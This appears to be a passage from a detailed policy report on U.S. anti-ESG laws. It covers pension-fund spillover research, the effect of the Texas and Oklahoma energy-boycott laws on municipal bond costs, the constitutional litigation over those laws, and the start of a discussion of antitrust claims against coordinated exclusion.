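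*Anti-ESG Policy Spillovers* (Sun, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether laws restricting how public pensions invest affect the companies that pension funds own shares in. It examines 30 such laws in 16 states and the shareholdings of 32 large state pension funds, worth about $680 billion. The sample covers 2,605 companies from 2018 to 2023, excluding those headquartered in the states that had passed the laws. The paper compares changes in ESG scores between companies partly owned by the restricted pension funds and companies that were not.

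The more exposed companies' scores fell by 2.5–3% of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that would take a company from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The effect is small, but Sun and colleagues found plausible reasons for it. Within three quarters of a law's passage, the restricted funds had sold some of their shares in companies with strong ESG records. Exposed companies also received fewer shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues, and those proposals succeeded less often. Scores fell mainly among companies based in Republican-leaning states.

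The two studies could both be right about whether pension funds follow their politicians, though they seem to disagree. Rajgopal and colleagues found that funds in Republican and Democratic states had similar exposure to energy and technology. Sun and colleagues found that funds responded to new laws with modest trades between companies or fewer shareholder proposals, which needn't change a fund's industry exposure much. The spillover result can't be attributed to restricted lists, because most of the laws behind it are financial-factors rules, which don't require a list.

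### Policies and loans

The lists have most clearly changed what firms publish and which groups they belong to. U.S. Bancorp and BMO withdrew written policies, and BlackRock left one alliance and reduced its role in another. Neither Moore nor Hegar produced figures showing that a bank had lent more to coal, oil or gas producers as a result.

Tate reports that six of the nine firms on West Virginia's 2024 list were among the top banks financing coal-burning utilities, according to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Another, BlackRock, was financing EQT, the state's biggest natural gas producer. The list is therefore a poor guide to how much money a bank provides to fossil fuel companies. These facts don't prove that Moore misapplied the law, because a bank can refuse to finance new mines and still be a major lender to coal-burning utilities.

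Moore defended the list as a way to protect the state's economy. In the latest fiscal year, coal, oil and gas companies had paid nearly $769 million in severance taxes, which states charge on the extraction of natural resources. That was 13% of West Virginia's general revenue. A bank that deletes a coal policy from its website adds nothing to that revenue unless it also makes a loan it would otherwise have refused.

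Moore's successor, Larry Pack, raised a similar concern in November 2025, saying that financial institutions had abandoned the language of ESG since Donald Trump's election but that many continued the same practices, and "actions speak louder than words". He then added Santander to the list after reviewing its ESG policies and other public statements.

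## What the Texas and Oklahoma laws did to municipal borrowing costs

An energy-boycott law can raise the interest a city pays on its debt by limiting which banks the city may hire. The best evidence comes from Texas, where five large banks stopped handling municipal bonds in September 2021, when Senate Bills 13 and 19 took effect. Garrett and Ivanov (2023), in *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, found that borrowing costs rose noticeably over the next eight months for the cities and school districts that had relied on those banks. Whether the increase lasted, or whether Oklahoma's law had a similar effect, is much less clear.

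### How a city sells bonds

A city that needs $20 million for a water plant can borrow it by issuing bonds, agreeing to pay investors regular interest and repay them by a set date. It usually sells all the bonds to an underwriter, a bank that resells them to mutual funds and individuals.

In a competitive sale, the city decides how much to borrow and when to repay it, then invites sealed bids from banks. The bank that offers the lowest interest rate for the whole issue wins. In a negotiated sale, the city picks an underwriter before setting the terms, and the two design and price the bonds together. Negotiation gives a city more flexibility when the market is unsettled, but researchers disagree about whether it costs more. Texas issuers use each method roughly half the time.

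Fewer bidders can raise the rate because each remaining bank can bid higher with less risk of being undercut. Suppose a bank would break even by taking the bonds at 3%. It would prefer to bid 3.1% and keep the difference, but the more rivals it faces, the more likely one of them is to undercut it. The city may also lose the bank that would have made the lowest bid. TriplePundit describes a small Texas city that lost $277,334 on a bond sale because the new law led it to miss the most competitive bid.

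Texas had 62 regular underwriters, and its average issuer received 5.5 bids per auction, compared with 4.6 in other states. Losing a bidder should matter less where many others remain, so one might have expected the loss of five underwriters to have little effect on borrowing costs.

### The banks that left Texas

Underwriters file a letter with the attorney general to confirm that they comply with the Texas laws. Bank of America, Citigroup, Fidelity Capital Markets, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase filed no letter, and all five stopped bidding when the laws took effect. Their combined share of new Texas bonds fell from about 35% to zero.

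These banks tended to handle the largest deals, with an average size of $135 million, compared with $21 million for other underwriters. They also depended less on Texas, which accounted for about 8% of their bids nationwide, compared with 21% for the underwriters that stayed. A state that threatens to withhold its business is most likely to lose the banks that need it least, which in Texas were some of the biggest.

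The five left because of the written promise that both laws require in public contracts, not because of the comptroller's restricted list, which first appeared a year later and named none of them. For most of the five, the promise about guns probably mattered more than the one about oil. After mass shootings in Las Vegas and Parkland, Florida, Citigroup adopted a policy in 2018 against dealing with retailers that sold guns to people under 21 or without background checks. Bank of America, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs adopted firearms policies of their own. Garrett and Ivanov think these four banks were targets of SB 19, the firearms law, in particular.

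Both laws took effect on the same day, so the study can only estimate their combined cost. SB 13 alone might have driven out fewer banks and cost much less.

### Separating the laws from the market

Garrett, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and Ivanov, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared issuers that had relied heavily on the five banks with issuers that had not. Interest rates change all the time, so simply comparing Texas bonds before and after September 2021 would prove little. Because cities tend to keep the same underwriters for years, they measured each issuer's reliance by the share of its bonds, by dollar value, that the five banks had underwritten between 2007 and 2016. The share was zero for the Mesquite school district near Dallas and about 70% for the Pflugerville school district near Austin. If the banks' exit raised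 borrowing costs, Pflugerville's should have risen relative to Mesquite's.

This method is called difference-in-differences, because it compares one group's change over time with another's. Their main regression is:

yⱼᵢₜ = λ (Shareᵢ × Afterₜ) + ψᵢ + φₜ + δₘ + εⱼᵢₜ

Here y is the yield on bond issue j, sold by issuer i on date t. The yield is the annual return to an investor who buys at the offering price, so it measures the cost of borrowing. Share is the issuer's past reliance on the five banks, and After equals 1 from September 2021 onward and 0 before. The term ψ removes lasting differences between issuers, such as a weak local tax base. The term φ removes whatever affected all Texas issuers on a given date, and δ removes differences due to the bond's maturity of m months. The term ε is the unexplained remainder. The regression also adjusts for the size of the issue.

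Garrett and Ivanov's λ is the extra yield, after the laws took effect, for an issuer whose reliance was one standard deviation higher. One standard deviation is 19 percentage points of an issuer's past borrowing.

The design has an obvious weakness. The five banks' customers were mostly large issuers, and something else could have hurt large issuers in late 2021. The authors therefore added bonds from the rest of the country, which gives a triple-difference regression:

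y = λ (Share × Texas × After) + γ (Share × After) + fixed effects + ε

The coefficient γ measures the change common to issuers that relied on these banks, whatever their state, so λ measures only the additional change in Texas, where the banks had left. The regression includes a fixed effect for each state in each month, so a general deterioration in Texas credit would not count as an effect of reliance.

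### What the exit cost

| Past reliance on the five banks | Extra yield, comparing Texas issuers (basis points) | Extra yield, comparing with other states (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional standard deviation | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| At least 20% of past borrowing | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| At least 50% of past borrowing | 38.1 | 40.7 |

An extra 41 basis points (0.41 percentage points) on a $20 million bond costs $82,000 a year while the full amount is outstanding. Texas bonds yielded only 2% on average in this period, so the increase for the most reliant issuers equaled roughly a fifth of their interest cost.

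The auction records are consistent with weaker competition. After the laws, issuers that had received more of their bids from the five banks attracted fewer bidders, and the winning rates were higher. Issuers that had used the five banks for at least half of their borrowing also became 23 percentage points more likely to sell their bonds by negotiation instead of auction. There was no clear fall in how much or how often they borrowed.

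Several checks support the view that the laws caused the increase in yields. Yields for reliant and non-reliant issuers had moved closely together from 2017 until the laws took effect. Tests that treated September of 2018, 2019 or 2020 as the start date showed no increase. There was still an increase of 27 basis points when the sample was reweighted so that reliant and non-reliant Texas issuers were similar in size, maturity and other respects.

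To estimate the total cost, Garrett and Ivanov began with average reliance, which was 1.35 standard deviations when they gave larger bonds more weight. This implies an average increase of 1.35 × 10.7, or 14.4 basis points. Texas governments issued $31.8 billion of bonds in the eight months. The final ingredient is duration, which here means roughly the number of years of extra interest, valued in today's money. It is 11.0 years if the issuers leave their bonds outstanding to maturity, and 6.2 if they repay at the first opportunity:

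$31.8 billion × 0.00144 × 11.0 ≈ $504 million

$31.8 billion × 0.00144 × 6.2 ≈ $284 million

An earlier version of the paper used older data and produced a range of $303 million to $532 million, which still appears in Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here's What It Cost*. Both ranges are for the extra cost to Texas cities over the life of the bonds, not over eight months.

The true uncertainty is wider than either range suggests, because the ends of each range differ only in when issuers are assumed to repay. The estimate of 10.7 basis points has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. Combining the ends of that interval with the two durations gives a total between $50 million and $920 million. The estimate also depends somewhat on the controls, since a simpler triple-difference regression gives 6.5 basis points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The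 evidence for the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but the headline figure is less certain.

Garrett and Ivanov also estimated that the five banks lost $54 million in underwriting revenue by leaving, or up to $95 million by a method that includes profits from later trading. On their central estimates, Texas borrowers lost at least three times as much as the banks did.

### Who received the extra interest?

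The paper's preferred explanation, reached largely by elimination, is that the remaining underwriters faced less competition and took larger profits. The shift to negotiated sales could account for at most about 15% of the increase, and differences between the old and new underwriters for about 2%. The paper acknowledges that the remaining banks may also have been short of capacity, or that cities may have lost something of value when long relationships with underwriters ended.

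Garrett and Ivanov also looked for underpricing, which occurs when an underwriter offers new bonds too cheaply and their price then rises. A bank that struggled to find the right investors might have to underprice. They compared the offering price with what customers paid over the following 30 days and found no significant effect, but they warn that 30 days may be too short to detect a problem.

This result counts against the idea that the new underwriters placed bonds badly, but it also complicates the explanation that borrowing costs rose because underwriters faced less competition. If underwriters were buying bonds at lower prices and keeping the gain, they should have resold them above the offering price or taken larger fees. If they did neither, most of the extra interest must have gone to investors. The departed banks may have had access to investors who would accept lower yields. Customers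 bought the affected bonds in smaller amounts after the laws took effect, which suggests that the new underwriters were selling more to individuals and less through the large banks' national networks.

### Whether the cost lasted

The study's sample ends in April 2022, when Citigroup returned to underwrite a $1.2 billion deal for Dallas Fort Worth International Airport. JPMorgan filed a letter of compliance on May 13 and told the comptroller that it made its decisions for "ordinary business reasons", which closely follows the wording of the exception in SB 13. Fidelity also returned. Garrett and Ivanov found little evidence that any of these banks had changed their policies, so the Texas market may have recovered partly because banks became more comfortable with the law's wording.

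Around the same time, state officials sent letters to other underwriters, some of which seem to have left the market for weeks at a time. A city's past reliance on the original five was therefore no longer a good indicator of whether it had lost its bank. The paper refers to "the dissipation of the short-run effects" and leaves the long-run cost uncertain. It includes a figure of $416 million a year, but this assumes that the higher rates eventually apply to all $289 billion of Texas public debt, that no new banks enter and that enforcement doesn't weaken. By mid-2022, conditions already differed from that scenario.

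Daniel G. Garrett's profile page at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago now lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*. Acceptance by a leading journal adds weight to the eight-month estimate but doesn't settle what happened afterwards. Justin Marlowe, who directs a center on municipal finance at the University of Chicago, told The Bond Buyer in 2024 that the Wharton study and others had done "a pretty good job" of showing an impact, but that better data was needed to show whether it had continued.

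Disruption certainly increased. Citigroup and Barclays were both losing Texas deals by early 2024. S&P Global's *Texas ousts Barclays over net-zero policies, raising bond market concerns* put Barclays' share of the market at only 3%, but Garrett thought a series of such exclusions could add up. *Texas Muni Borrowers Bemoan Anti-ESG Laws Restricting Banks* (Albright, 2024) reported that Houston's treasury director told bankers and lawyers at a conference that the attorney general and the comptroller were the people who really needed to be there.

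Gillers (2024), in *Texas Ban on Woke Banks Opens Door for Smaller Firms*, noted that Bank of America and Wells Fargo had pulled back in Texas, but that big banks were retreating from municipal bonds across the country because higher interest rates and weak borrowing had reduced their profits. Any decline in the number of large banks in Texas by 2024 therefore cannot be attributed to the state's laws alone.

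In the column *Texas Represents the Tip of a Melting Municipal Bond Iceberg*, Winkler (2026) argues that the damage lasted. He compares Texas with California, whose bonds have lower credit ratings. Texas's borrowing costs relative to California's are now about 0.3 percentage points higher than their average in the 16 years before 2023, or an extra $3 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed.

This is weak evidence about SB 13. The comparison doesn't control for the type of bond, and Winkler also argues that investors are charging Texas for its exposure to extreme weather, which would widen the gap without any anti-ESG law. Florida's gap with California has grown by about as much, but Florida has both anti-ESG rules and unusual exposure to storms. Winkler also reports that Texas let JPMorgan and others underwrite again after they left a climate alliance, so their absence can't easily explain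 a gap in 2026.

### The Texas business study and the state's defenders

In March 2024, the Texas Association of Business, a lobby whose members include ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips, joined the critics. It had commissioned a study from TXP, an Austin consulting firm. According to InvestmentNews' *Texas anti-ESG laws costing state more than $700M, study says* (2024), TXP found that the two laws had reduced Texas's economic activity by about $669 million over two fiscal years and its employment by 3,034 full-time jobs. SB 13 was meant to protect such companies, but their membership doesn't show that they agreed with the lobby's criticism.

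The study had a serious problem because it relied on the Texas Bond Review Board's average underwriting costs, which the board had weighted differently for 2022 and 2023 than for earlier years. The board corrected the averages in May 2024. Isaac and Ginn report in *Texas Anti-ESG Laws Are Working as Intended* that the correction reduced the average underwriting cost for those two years from $12.03 to $6.38 per $1,000 of bonds. The average for 2015 to 2021 was $6.03.

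The correction removes most of the cost that TXP had estimated. TXP put direct costs at $270 million a year, which falls to about $16 million if scaled down in line with the corrected increase, and the laws may not have caused even this small rise. The Texas Association of Business added a note about the data to its study, The Bond Buyer reported, but continued to argue that weaker competition was hurting taxpayers, as other analyses had found. Garrett had told InvestmentNews that he was slightly surprised by how close TXP's estimate was to his own, but after the correction the similarity no longer supports either study.

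Isaac is a former state representative who runs the American Energy Institute, a group that promotes fossil fuels, and Ginn is a fellow there. Their report doesn't list a funder. They have much less of a case against Garrett and Ivanov's Wharton study, which used bond yields and auction bids, data that the Bond Review Board's restatement doesn't affect. Their only argument is that the study measured interest and not fees, and that fees, which weaker competition would probably raise first, had not risen.

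That argument deserves some weight because it is unclear who received the extra interest. But banks in an auction compete on the interest rate, so there is no particular reason to expect fees to change first. The board's figures are also averages for all local issuers over two fiscal years, and 16 of those 24 months fall after the period that Garrett and Ivanov studied. Such an average could easily hide a temporary increase among the issuers that relied most on the departing banks. The corrected data suggest that any lasting effect on fees was small, but they are weaker evidence that the banks' exit did no harm.

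Hegar, as Texas comptroller, objected more broadly in a June 2024 letter to two Democratic members of Congress. He wrote that so many factors affect a bond's cost, including credit quality, issue size and the general level of interest rates, that no one could accurately attribute "transitory adjustments" in the market to the laws, even in part. This is a fair criticism of a before-and-after comparison, but Garrett and Ivanov designed their regressions to deal with most of these factors. Hegar would need to identify something else that affected the five banks' Texas customers in September 2021 but not similar issuers elsewhere. He may be right, however, that the adjustments were transitory.

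### Oklahoma and the projections for other states

Oklahoma's law took effect in November 2022, and the treasurer published a restricted list in May 2023. Wells Fargo, one of the listed banks, resigned as lead manager of a $500 million bond sale for the state's turnpike authority. The Bond Buyer's *Borrowing costs rose in the wake of Oklahoma's anti-ESG law* describes a study by Travis Roach, an economist at the University of Central Oklahoma, which the Oklahoma Rural Association released in April 2024. Roach compared Oklahoma's bonds with those of four states without a similar law. He found that Oklahoma's borrowing costs had risen by an average of 59 basis points, adding $184.7 million to the cost of about $4.6 billion in bonds.

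The estimate looks too large. It is about four times the average effect that Garrett and Ivanov calculated for Texas, where banks holding more than a third of the market left at once. It also covers 17 months, about six of them before the treasurer had named any bank. Roach measured the coupon, the fixed interest payment on a bond's face value, but the yield is a better measure. Investors often pay more than face value for a bond with a high coupon, which gives the city extra money at the start, so a higher coupon doesn't always mean more expensive borrowing.

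Writing for the American Energy Institute, Ginn and Byron Schlomach attacked the study. Carter (2024) publicized their critique for the Oklahoma Council of Public Affairs, a conservative think tank, in *Anti-ESG law not harming cities' borrowing costs, study finds*. Their best point is about Roach's choice of comparison states. He left out neighboring New Mexico, and they questioned whether borrowing costs in the four states he chose had moved in parallel with Oklahoma's before the law, which a difference-in-differences estimate depends on. They blamed the Biden administration's oil policies for raising Oklahoma's costs, but this is less convincing because Biden had taken office almost two years before the law took effect.

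Paul Tice of the National Center for Energy Analytics, another critic, pointed out that the average yield on an index of Oklahoma municipal bonds had fallen by 14 basis points since October 2022 and had moved in step with the national market. But an index tracks bonds that investors already trade. A city that loses its underwriter pays more when it sells new bonds, and this needn't affect the price of existing ones.

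Roach's later paper with Burdina covers 68,000 bonds and gives a slightly lower estimate of 53 basis points, or $164 million, according to Backer's *Cutting off the fiscal nose*. It also reports that the city of Stillwater abandoned street and water projects because it could no longer borrow from Bank of America. The next-best offer was 0.7 percentage points higher and would have cost the city nearly $1.2 million more. The case shows how a restricted list can affect a borrower with no part in the dispute over oil, though one city's experience can't establish a statewide average.

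Econsult Solutions, a Philadelphia consulting firm, produced a much lower figure for Oklahoma of $49 million over 12 months. Its projection also covered Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Missouri and West Virginia. Banking Exchange's *The Mounting Cost of Anti-ESG Movements* gives the combined range for all six states as $264 million to $708 million a year. Econsult did the work for the Sunrise Project, a climate nonprofit, as Isaac and Ginn pointed out. The more important limitation is that Econsult applied the Texas estimates to other states, so its projection is not independent evidence. It also assumes that comparable banks would leave and stay away, which they mostly didn't do even in Texas.

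Oklahoma politicians seem to have taken the problem seriously before Roach's study appeared. In February 2024 the state senate voted 42 to 1 to exempt local governments and school districts from the law, and the deputy treasurer acknowledged that including them had had "unintended consequences". The next month the house voted 78 to 15 for a separate bill that would have limited the contract ban to state agencies and extended the law's protection to timber, mining and agriculture.

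## Court rulings on anti-ESG laws

To get an energy-boycott law struck down, opponents must show that it violates the state or federal constitution, even if it costs the state's cities a good deal of money. Opponents have won most of the rulings so far, but with limited effect. Texas is enforcing its law while it appeals, and the Oklahoma ruling protects only one pension system.

The Texas case depends largely on whether refusing to deal with an industry is protected expression or ordinary commercial conduct, and each side can cite a Supreme Court precedent. The First Amendment limits how a state may punish a bank for refusing to lend to coal companies if the refusal is part of a political protest. If it is only a business decision, the state may be free to refuse to do business with the bank.

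### The precedents on boycotts

*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) arose after Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, boycotted white-owned shops to demand racial equality. The merchants sued over their lost business and won in the state courts. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protected the boycott's nonviolent activities. Opponents of anti-boycott laws cite the case to show that people may act together to withhold their business for a political purpose.

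A state can argue that *Claiborne* protected the meetings, marches and speeches that sustained the boycott, but not each shopper's decision to buy elsewhere. It is also unclear how much a case about citizens seeking equal rights helps a bank.

States prefer to cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). A group of law schools wanted to restrict military recruiters in protest at the armed forces' policy on gay service members, but Congress had denied federal funds to universities that didn't give recruiters equal access. The Court upheld the condition. It reasoned that a school's treatment of recruiters is conduct that conveys no message unless the school explains it, and that the schools remained free to criticize the policy.

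*Arkansas Times v. Waldrip* (2022) extended this reasoning to boycotts. A newspaper challenged an Arkansas law requiring public contractors to promise not to boycott Israel. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the state, reasoning that commercial decisions of this kind are "invisible to observers unless explained". The newspaper could still criticize Israel or protest against the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit wrote in May 2026 that no other federal appeals court had ruled on the merits of such a challenge.

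### American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar

On February 3, 2026, Judge Alan Albright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas held that SB 13 was overbroad and vague. He ruled without a trial and blocked both the contract rule and the divestment rule.

A law is overbroad if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the conduct the state may legitimately regulate. A court can then block the whole law, including its legitimate uses, because people outside the case might otherwise keep quiet for fear of it. Albright focused on the clause that treats "any action" intended to penalize energy companies as a boycott. He thought its plain meaning covered speaking about the risks of fossil fuels, campaigning against them and joining groups that do so. Two of the plaintiff's members regularly did such things. Etho Capital joined a climate strike in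 2019, and Sphere took part in an online march against oil companies in 2024.

Albright cited *Claiborne* to show that the First Amendment protects such speech and association. He didn't have to decide whether it also protects a bank's refusal to make a loan, so his overbreadth ruling doesn't directly contradict *Arkansas Times*. He also relied on two earlier decisions by federal judges in Texas, who had objected to identical words in the state's Israel law. The Fifth Circuit later threw out both decisions on jurisdictional grounds, so it has never decided what the words mean.

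A law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it forbids, and courts demand more precision when speech is at stake. Albright thought the exception for ordinary business purposes made SB 13 more puzzling. He found it difficult to imagine conduct that was neither exempt under it nor protected expression.

*FAIR* and *Arkansas Times* suggest that he may have overlooked refusals to do business that convey no message to outsiders. For example, a bank might quietly reject a profitable coal loan, without any business reason, because its directors disapprove of coal. An outsider would see only that the loan wasn't made. SB 13's sponsors would probably say that they meant the law to target exactly this conduct.

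An appeals court that agreed could still uphold the law by reading "any action" to mean any commercial action, like the refusals and terminations before it in the definition. Texas argued that SB 13 covers only commercial conduct, and the Eighth Circuit read Arkansas's law as covering only economic decisions. The comptroller made this reading harder to defend in Texas by inviting listed companies to leave sustainable-investing associations, since belonging to an association is not a refusal to do business with anyone.

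### The stay and the law's present force

Texas asked Albright to suspend his injunction during the appeal, but he refused on April 14, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock*. The state had argued that it was acting as a market participant (an ordinary investor or buyer) rather than a regulator. Albright thought this argument was unlikely to succeed and considered the state's warnings about its contracts speculative.

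On May 29 the Fifth Circuit granted the stay in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026) noted that two judges appointed by Democrats, James Graves and Dana Douglas, joined Ho in the order but not in his separate opinion. Courts deciding on a stay consider the harm to each side during the appeal as well as who is likely to win, so the order does not show that a majority of the panel considers SB 13 constitutional.

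Ho wrote that the law is "about spending, not speech" and regulates only investment decisions. He compared it to federal nondiscrimination conditions, which the Supreme Court has long accepted. That comparison is a strong argument against the view that a state may never attach conditions to its business. It is a weaker reply to Albright, who objected to the words "any action" and to the law's vagueness, neither of which Ho discussed.

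Writing for a public-interest law firm that supports Texas, Stephens and Kilcullen (2026) develop the argument about spending in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Liberty Justice Center in Support of Defendants-Appellants*. They point out that federal law has barred the government from employing Pinkerton detectives since the 1890s, and that the debates behind the ban never treated it as a free speech problem. But they acknowledge that while a government may decide what it pays for, it may not use the payment to control the recipient's protected speech or conduct elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court applied this limit to a rule that required groups to condemn prostitution to receive federal money for HIV prevention.

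This limit is a bigger problem for the contract rule than for the divestment rule. A pension fund that sells a bank's shares is deciding what to own, whereas the contract rule makes a paving contractor promise how it will treat energy companies in work unrelated to the road the city is buying. Stephens and Kilcullen concede in a footnote that their reasoning may not extend to the parts of SB 13 that don't concern securities. Even so, a contractor would have to show that its refusal to deal is protected, and under *Arkansas Times* it isn't.

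For now, Texas can enforce all of SB 13, including listing firms, making pension funds sell shares in those firms and requiring the promise from contractors. Latham & Watkins' *Fifth Circuit Grants Stay of Injunction Blocking the Anti-ESG “Boycott Law”* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not resolve the merits, and cites a June 3 letter in which the attorney general's office indicated that it would resume enforcement. The Fifth Circuit has not reversed Albright's declaration that the law is unconstitutional, and news outlets had reported no ruling on the merits by early December 2026.

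### Keenan v. Russ

The Oklahoma case concerns the purposes for which a state may use its employees' retirement money, and has little to do with what a bank may say or refuse to do. The plaintiff, Don Keenan, was a retired state employee who had also worked as human resources director at an oil refinery. According to Southwest Ledger's *Oklahoma Supreme Court sides with pension system in lawsuit against State Treasurer*, he objected to the treasurer making political statements with retirees' money, not to oil and gas.

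BlackRock and State Street, both on the treasurer's list, managed about 64.7% of the assets in the Oklahoma Public Employees Retirement System's main pension plan in May 2023. Southwest Ledger reported that this came to $6.8 billion. The system's trustees estimated that divestment would cost $9.7 million in commissions, taxes and fees, and voted 9 to 1 to use the law's exemption. Oklahoma Watch's *Oklahoma Public Employees Pension System Takes Exemption to Banking Law* (2023) identifies the lone opponent as the treasurer, Todd Russ, a board member. Russ then wrote to the trustees that they had defied the "letter and spirit" of the law and should hold another hearing. Keenan sued him that December.

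Oklahoma's constitution requires the state to hold the assets of its public retirement systems "for the exclusive purpose" of paying for benefits, refunds and the cost of running the system. In *Keenan v. Russ*, decided on April 7, 2026, the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the state's energy-boycott law gave trustees a second purpose, discouraging financial firms from boycotting energy companies. The court therefore held the entire law unconstitutional as applied to the pension system in the case.

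Russ had argued that the costs of switching managers were trivial for some funds, and that lower fees or better performance could offset the larger costs over several years. He may have been right, since $9.7 million is only about 0.14% of the assets the two firms managed. But the majority objected to the second purpose regardless of the cost.

The exemption for fiduciary duty didn't save the law either. The majority read the law as still binding trustees whenever they found no conflict with their duty to members, which would force them to divest for a reason the constitution doesn't allow them to consider.

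Chief Justice Dustin Rowe was the only dissenter who would have upheld the law. He pointed out that the same constitutional clause says the state shall invest the money "as provided by law", which in his view lets legislators rule out some investments. The majority accepted that a statute may supplement the clause if it serves members better, but not if it adds another goal. The other two dissenters objected on procedural grounds. Dana Kuehn thought Keenan had sued the wrong official, because only the attorney general could enforce the law and the trustees had already exempted themselves. John Kane thought the case should have ended when Keenan died in 2025.

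The majority expressly declined to say how the law applies to other state bodies. Its reasoning would probably protect other state pension systems, because the clause covers all of them, but it does not help a city that wants to hire a listed underwriter. According to Southwest Ledger's *Supreme Court rules state regulators erred in suspending franchise fees*, the trial judge, Sheila Stinson, had also relied on freedom of speech, because a state may not make its benefits depend on endorsing a particular message. The supreme court left the free speech question open.

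The exclusive-purpose argument also applies to pro-ESG laws. If Oklahoma's legislature ordered the same pension system to sell its oil shares to fight climate change, a retiree could presumably bring the same lawsuit.

### A law aimed at advice

Texas went further in June 2025 with Senate Bill 2337, which regulates proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote at company meetings. Two of them, Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), have about 98% of the market.

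Columbia Law School's *AG Investigations and Copycat Anti-ESG Legislation Proliferate Despite Losses in Court* describes the law's requirements. An adviser that takes ESG factors into account must explain to its clients and to the company concerned how it weighed them. It must also declare that its advice "subordinates the financial interests of shareholders to other objectives", even if it considered climate risk only because of the effect on profits. An adviser that recommends voting against management must set out its financial analysis. Advisers that side with management, or that put religious or libertarian values first, have no such duty.

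This Texas law applies to advice that private firms sell to private clients, so the state can't defend it as a decision about its own spending. Glass Lewis and ISS argue that the law discriminates by viewpoint and forces them to make statements they disagree with. They also call it vague and argue that federal law on pensions and investment advisers overrides it.

Albright, who also had this case, issued a preliminary injunction in August 2025, days before the law was to take effect. The injunction stops the state from enforcing SB 2337 against Glass Lewis and ISS, but private plaintiffs may still sue them under the law, and the state may still pursue other advisers. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and other nonprofits have sued to block state enforcement against everyone. They fear that they could count as proxy advisers, since the law's definition covers anyone paid for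 research on shareholder votes.

By early March 2026, Albright had not published his reasons and a trial was still to come. Texas had appealed the injunction, then dropped the appeal. The litigation hadn't discouraged other states. Kentucky passed a similar law over its governor's veto in 2025, and Columbia Law School lists bills in ten more states in the first two months of 2026.

A recent ruling against climate regulation may help the advisers. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit blocked California from making large companies report their climate-related financial risks and indirect emissions. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reported that California may still require companies to disclose their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The US Chamber of Commerce, which brought the case with other business groups, called the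 ruling a First Amendment victory, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

The decision doesn't bind courts in Texas. But if a state can't make an oil company publish a report on climate risk, it is hard to see why it could make an adviser disparage its own advice. A company can at least measure its emissions, whereas the declaration in SB 2337 is a matter of opinion, and an adviser who considers climate risk a financial risk would think it false.

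### Which laws could survive

The three lines of attack threaten different kinds of statute. The table gives a rough estimate of how each kind would fare, assuming other courts find the rulings against these laws persuasive.

| Kind of law | Overbreadth and vagueness | Pension money for members alone | Compelled speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to divest from firms that take "any action" against energy companies | At risk | Fails where a state constitution has a clause like Oklahoma's | Survives |
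| Contract ban with the same definition | At risk | Survives | Uncertain, if the required promise covers speech |
| Contract ban limited to refusing or ending business | Probably survives | Survives | Probably survives |
| Financial-factors rule for managers of public money | Survives if clearly written | Survives | Survives |
| Required warnings on ESG advice | At risk | Survives | Probably fails |

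A financial-factors rule is fairly safe from legal challenge because it governs how a manager invests the state's own money and requires much the same loyalty to pension members that the Oklahoma court required. A court could still strike down a poorly drafted rule. Columbia Law School considers Tennessee's law especially vague because it forbids managers to consider ESG factors that "may not be material".

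The same article lists Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Kentucky and Utah as states with laws comparable to SB 13. Albright's ruling doesn't bind courts in any of them. Arkansas is probably in the strongest position, because federal judges there have to follow *Arkansas Times*. If the Fifth Circuit ruled against SB 13, appeals courts would disagree, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to take up the question.

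Legislators could also avoid much of the legal risk by redrafting their laws. Texas's firearms law, SB 19, already comes close to a version that could survive all three challenges, because it covers only refusing or ending business and doesn't order divestment. Opponents of energy-boycott laws might gain little if states copied it, because for most of the banks that left Texas in 2021, the promise SB 19 requires about guns probably mattered more than the one SB 13 requires.

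## Antitrust claims against coordinated exclusion

If firms act together to shun an industry, a state can sue them under the federal antitrust laws, with or without an energy-boycott law. The antitrust laws avoid many of the constitutional objections to SB 13 because they apply to business in general and don't mention fossil fuels. Texas and other states have used them against three of the world's largest asset managers. Chatbot subscribers have since used them against AI companies whose leaders spoke in favor of slowing AI development.

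### Why acting together is riskier

A bank may ordinarily turn away any customer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so it doesn't apply to a firm acting alone. A single firm can still break the law by monopolizing a market, but few banks or fund managers could do so.

Suppose a coal company can borrow from ten banks. If one stops lending, the other nine can compete for the business, and the company may pay little more for its loans. If all ten agree to stop, it has no bank left to borrow from. Campaigners want this outcome, and joint pledges make it easier to reach because a bank worries less about losing customers to rivals that have made the same promise.

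A plaintiff under Section 1 must prove that the defendants made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade in a particular market. The agreement is often the hardest to prove. Ten banks might all stop financing coal in the same year without any agreement, because they read the same forecasts or faced the same protesters. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", such as a shared motive to conspire, or conduct that would have hurt each firm if it had acted alone.

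Some agreements, such as price-fixing by competitors, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without studying their effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", where the plaintiff has to show harm to competition, usually through higher prices, lower output or worse products. Damage to one company isn't enough if its customers can buy from someone else.

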